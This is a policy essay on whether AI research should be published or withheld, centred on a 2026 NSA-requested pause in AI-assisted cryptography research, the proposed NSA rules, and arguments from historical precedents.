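Better methods also partly replace chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory using methods a year out of date would need about 2.8 times (2^(12/8)) as much computing power to match one using current methods. If Washington restricts chips but allows the methods to be published, it undoes part of the restriction's effect. However, this calculation overstates what secrecy could achieve, because a rival also invents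 its own methods and reads those published elsewhere.

The case for restricting publication would fail if rivals got secret methods about as quickly as published ones. The best-documented example so far suggests they do, since OpenAI withheld the method behind o1 and DeepSeek published R1 only 130 days later. But DeepSeek had already been working on similar ideas, and it might have been faster if OpenAI had published its method. A fair test would need to measure how long rivals took to get a dozen methods, some published and some withheld.

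### The case for publishing

Secrets leak as engineers change jobs, and a company that announces an impressive result shows its rivals what is worth attempting. But without publication, researchers at home don't get the details they need to improve on the work or find its mistakes. The studies of secret patents suggest that this loss can be substantial, especially among inventors the government doesn't already know.

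Outside checking matters most for safety, since a company has reasons to judge its own model favorably. Bostrom thought openness about safety measures was plausibly good for present and future generations, even though he worried about openness in science and code. A laboratory can try to follow this advice by publishing its safety work and keeping its training methods private. But outsiders often can't check a claim about a model's safety without knowing how the developer trained it.

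Americans could also lose access to useful research if other countries restrict publication in response. Americans have been reading and using DeepSeek's methods since 2025, and Beijing has already drafted limits on AI exports. A formal American restriction would give Beijing another reason to limit papers too.

To refute the case for publishing, someone would have to show that a major Chinese advance came from an American paper, that Chinese laboratories would otherwise have lacked the idea for at least a year, and that Americans had made little use of it. The transformer is an obvious candidate because Chinese language models depend heavily on Google's 2017 paper. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also depend heavily on it, so it clearly fails the third condition.

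### A simple calculation

Some arithmetic helps show which facts matter. Let *T* be the number of months other laboratories would take to get a result without the paper, by discovering it or hiring someone who knows it. Let *A* be the months a rival needs to absorb the paper, and let *a* be the months a home laboratory needs. The home laboratory may need less time because its staff can phone the people who wrote the paper.

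Publication saves the rival T − A months, or nothing if A is larger than T. It saves T − a months at each home laboratory that lacked the result. If those laboratories do a share s of all the research at home, the average saving at home is s(T − a). Publishing helps the home side more than the rival when

s(T − a) > T − A

The numbers below are invented, but four months is close to the interval between the releases of o1 and R1. The second case resembles Fermi and Anderson's measurement of carbon, since German physicists made the same measurement and got it wrong.

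| | Method that others will soon find | Result that others will miss for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Months until others have it anyway (T) | 4 | 18 |
| Months for the rival to absorb the paper (A) | 3 | 3 |
| Months for a home laboratory to absorb it (a) | 1 | 1 |
| Share of home research that lacked it (s) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rival's gain, T − A | 1 month | 15 months |
| Average home gain, s(T − a) | 1.5 months | 8.5 months |
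| Better choice | Publish | Withhold |

Only T differs between the two cases. The gains are equal when

T = (A − sa) / (1 − s)

which is five months with these figures. If 80 percent of home research lacked the result instead of half, the break-even point would rise to eleven months. A government should therefore be readier to let a university publish something that is new to everyone than to let one company publish what its American competitors already know.

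The model's weakness is that nobody knows T when they have to decide whether to publish, as the carbon measurement showed. Home laboratories may also hear of an idea before foreign ones do, through gossip and hiring, in which case the paper saves them less than the figure in the table.

The model also treats a month saved at any American laboratory as equal to a month saved by the rival. If all that matters is who has the best AI model, and the laboratory that developed the new method already has the best one, publishing brings no immediate gain at home and can only help the rival catch up. This view is too pessimistic over several years, because other people improve on a published method and the laboratory that published it can use their improvements. People who agree on every number in the table may still disagree about publishing because they care about different periods.

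### Restricting only dangerous findings

Most AI papers could not help anyone attack a computer network or make a pathogen, so one possibility is to restrict only the few that could. Computer security has a workable procedure for this. If an AI finds a flaw in a program, the AI's operator can tell the program's maker and publish after the repair, when the danger has mostly passed.

Restricting publication is harder in biology. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to omit details of experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The board reversed its advice about three months later, and the journals published both papers in 2012. The researchers had meanwhile agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Nobody can send out a repair for a flu virus, so it was much less clear what should end the restriction.

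A narrow rule will become the broad restriction it was meant to replace if its reviewers can't tell dangerous findings from ordinary ones, or if the list of dangerous subjects keeps growing. The government could let people judge whether this was happening by publishing how many papers it had delayed, in which fields and for how long, without revealing their contents.

### Controlling chips and access instead

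A government can also let scientists publish freely and control things that papers don't supply. Chips are physical goods that customs officers can seize, and a company can close a customer's account.

A finished model can also be far more dangerous than a paper on training methods, which cannot break into a computer system by itself. Senator Mark Warner, giving a second-hand account from the head of the NSA, said that Mythos had needed only hours to get into "almost all of our classified systems", Defense One reported.

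Chip controls would fail if Chinese laboratories matched American models despite good enforcement, either because they needed fewer chips or because they could make their own. Access controls would fail if distillers kept getting in through resellers, or if anyone could download a model that did the same job. An advantage of this approach is that these failures are easier to observe than the effect of a paper. But unlike a model, a code-breaking method may not require an American account or the newest chips once someone has it.

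### The cryptography pause

In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing attacks on cryptography that its AI had helped find. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presents two that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview, one on the digital signature scheme HAWK and the other on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use.

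HAWK is a cryptographic scheme meant to resist future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. An AI model, working largely on its own for about 60 hours, then found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. For the smallest test version, the symmetry cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million (Birch 2026, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*). Its designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme from the review run by NIST, the American standards agency. This is about the best outcome publication can have, since the flaw came out before people depended on the scheme.

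The laboratories were also making progress toward breaking encryption that people do depend on. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that they had been in private talks with the Trump administration since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that the work was going much faster than expected. They had not broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

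VandeHei was not sure that all the laboratories had complied, but two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. Geo News carried the 6 December report as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). According to one source, Anthropic had been on hold since October, and Google's research had nearly stopped in November. The NSA, Google and Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment.

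Outsiders had noticed the gap, much as Flerov did in 1942. In October Birch remarked that cryptography was "conspicuous by its absence" from the mathematics papers OpenAI had just released. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the laboratories were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells", and predicted that some would break cryptography in use. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), traces much of the early alarm to people misreading that prediction. They had to guess at what was being kept secret, and some guessed that encryption was already broken.

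A small leak at the end of November shows how AI may make secrets harder to keep. Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers who knew about a coming Anthropic paper, posted a hash of its title so that he could later prove he had known it. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Nobody can easily work backwards from it, but anyone who guesses the text can check the guess. Michael DeBono used Gemini and Claude Fable to try plausible titles until one matched (Aaronson, 2026, *Now It Can Be Told*). The leak did no harm, because Anthropic published the findings the same day.

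Those findings concerned lattice cryptography, the basis of some of the new post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Claude had found a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems much faster than anyone thought possible. Aaronson concluded that these problems could no longer count as hard for a quantum computer, though the algorithm was still impractical.

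On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had promptly reported them to the government. They also said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers.

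Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. But they said the new standards rest on different mathematics without the same weaknesses, which gives anyone looking for those weaknesses a reason to examine the older methods that the standards replace. The companies would have struggled to persuade people to change their encryption without revealing at least that much. Both plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

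### The NSA's proposals

According to Reuters' sources, the NSA is considering three rules, which it has shared with AI companies:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit the ability of commercial users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms with AI.
- The NSA would get a first look at significant AI-backed code-breaking results.

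The last two would mostly formalize what the companies already do. Anthropic and OpenAI showed the government their findings before announcing them, and they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The NSA also has a leading part in the government's voluntary program for testing models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

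Requiring clearances would be a much bigger change. Secret government work often requires them, but officials have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. The voluntary review that began in 1981 let cryptographers publish against the NSA's advice, whereas a clearance rule might stop them from even starting the research. American laboratories employ many foreign experts and would have to seek exemptions or give the work to American staff. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might even lose access to their own work because it had been classified.

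Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. The Commerce Department has traditionally controlled the spread of American cryptography, but its rules would be an awkward basis for requiring secrecy because they exempt published research. The companies may agree to the terms, as they did to the pause. That would avoid a court case but leave outside researchers with no decision to challenge. VandeHei compares the NSA's existing scrutiny of unreleased models, some of which the administration has rejected or pulled back, to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how the government has handled encryption.

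### Arguments for and against the pause

The government has a better case here than for most of its earlier restrictions on unclassified science. The danger is specific, since an attack on widely used encryption could expose private messages, payments and state secrets. Defenders need time to replace the old encryption, and the people asking for secrecy know the subject. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how it should be done.

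Altman, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (2026), also pointed out that designing a new cipher that resists attack requires looking for attacks on it, and those attacks may also work on older ciphers. A rule against finding weaknesses therefore also slows the search for replacements. The lattice results make this more serious, because the government is telling everyone to move to new methods just as researchers have found reasons to examine some of those methods' foundations more closely.

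Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing attacks on systems in use, but she objects to slowing the research itself, since potential adversaries can make the same discoveries. She won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her distinction between withholding a result and not looking for it is sound. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her view in their joint statement, without mentioning that they had paused their own research.

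Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort was doomed because foreign companies would do the work Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. That is true in the long run, but the NSA may need only a delay. American silence about carbon in 1940 also created only a temporary monopoly.

Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, gives historical reasons not to rely on the NSA alone. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that would have given the government access to people's communications. Matt Blaze, an outside computer scientist, found a serious flaw in it. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating cryptographic keys. NIST later withdrew the algorithm.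 The NSA also breaks codes, so it may want to keep a weakness secret for its own use when the public would be better off knowing about it. A right to see results first would give it more opportunities to do so, unless someone else could make it disclose the weaknesses it found.

How long a delay would last depends on how far behind China is. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. The commentator Nic Carter, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects Chinese open-weight models to make the same discoveries after six to nine months, and Mowshowitz expects it to take about twelve. These are guesses about models in general, and a foreign laboratory could find a particular attack sooner by luck or might already have it.

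Suppose a company needs seven months to replace its encryption, about the time Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed themselves. Publishing an attack now would expose the company for six months if a hostile intelligence service needed one month to use it. Keeping the attack secret would reduce the exposure to four months if the service discovered it after three months, and would prevent any exposure if the discovery took nine. Withholding the details therefore helps, especially if the rival is far behind. But an organisation that takes three years to change its encryption would be exposed for more than two years even in the nine-month case, and would gain far more by moving faster. Changing encryption also would not protect messages that an adversary had already recorded, and the NSA has warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now.

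Pausing research is harder to justify than withholding results, because a pause may leave weaknesses for someone else to find first. Anthropic has lost nearly two months. That is about two-thirds of the American lead in this field if China really is 90 days behind and has kept working, but only a sixth if China is twelve months behind. Mowshowitz, who supports letting the government decide, estimates that a pause gains between a few months and a year or two, and adds that defenders will know less in the meantime about what will break.

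The pause makes the most sense if the laboratories are likely to be robbed, because a thief can't steal an attack that nobody has worked out. But the companies are still training better models, and the models are a more valuable target. If China stole the weights of a model that could find these attacks, it could run the research on its own chips. So the NSA would have to secure the models as well as the results, and none of the three proposals Reuters described would do that.
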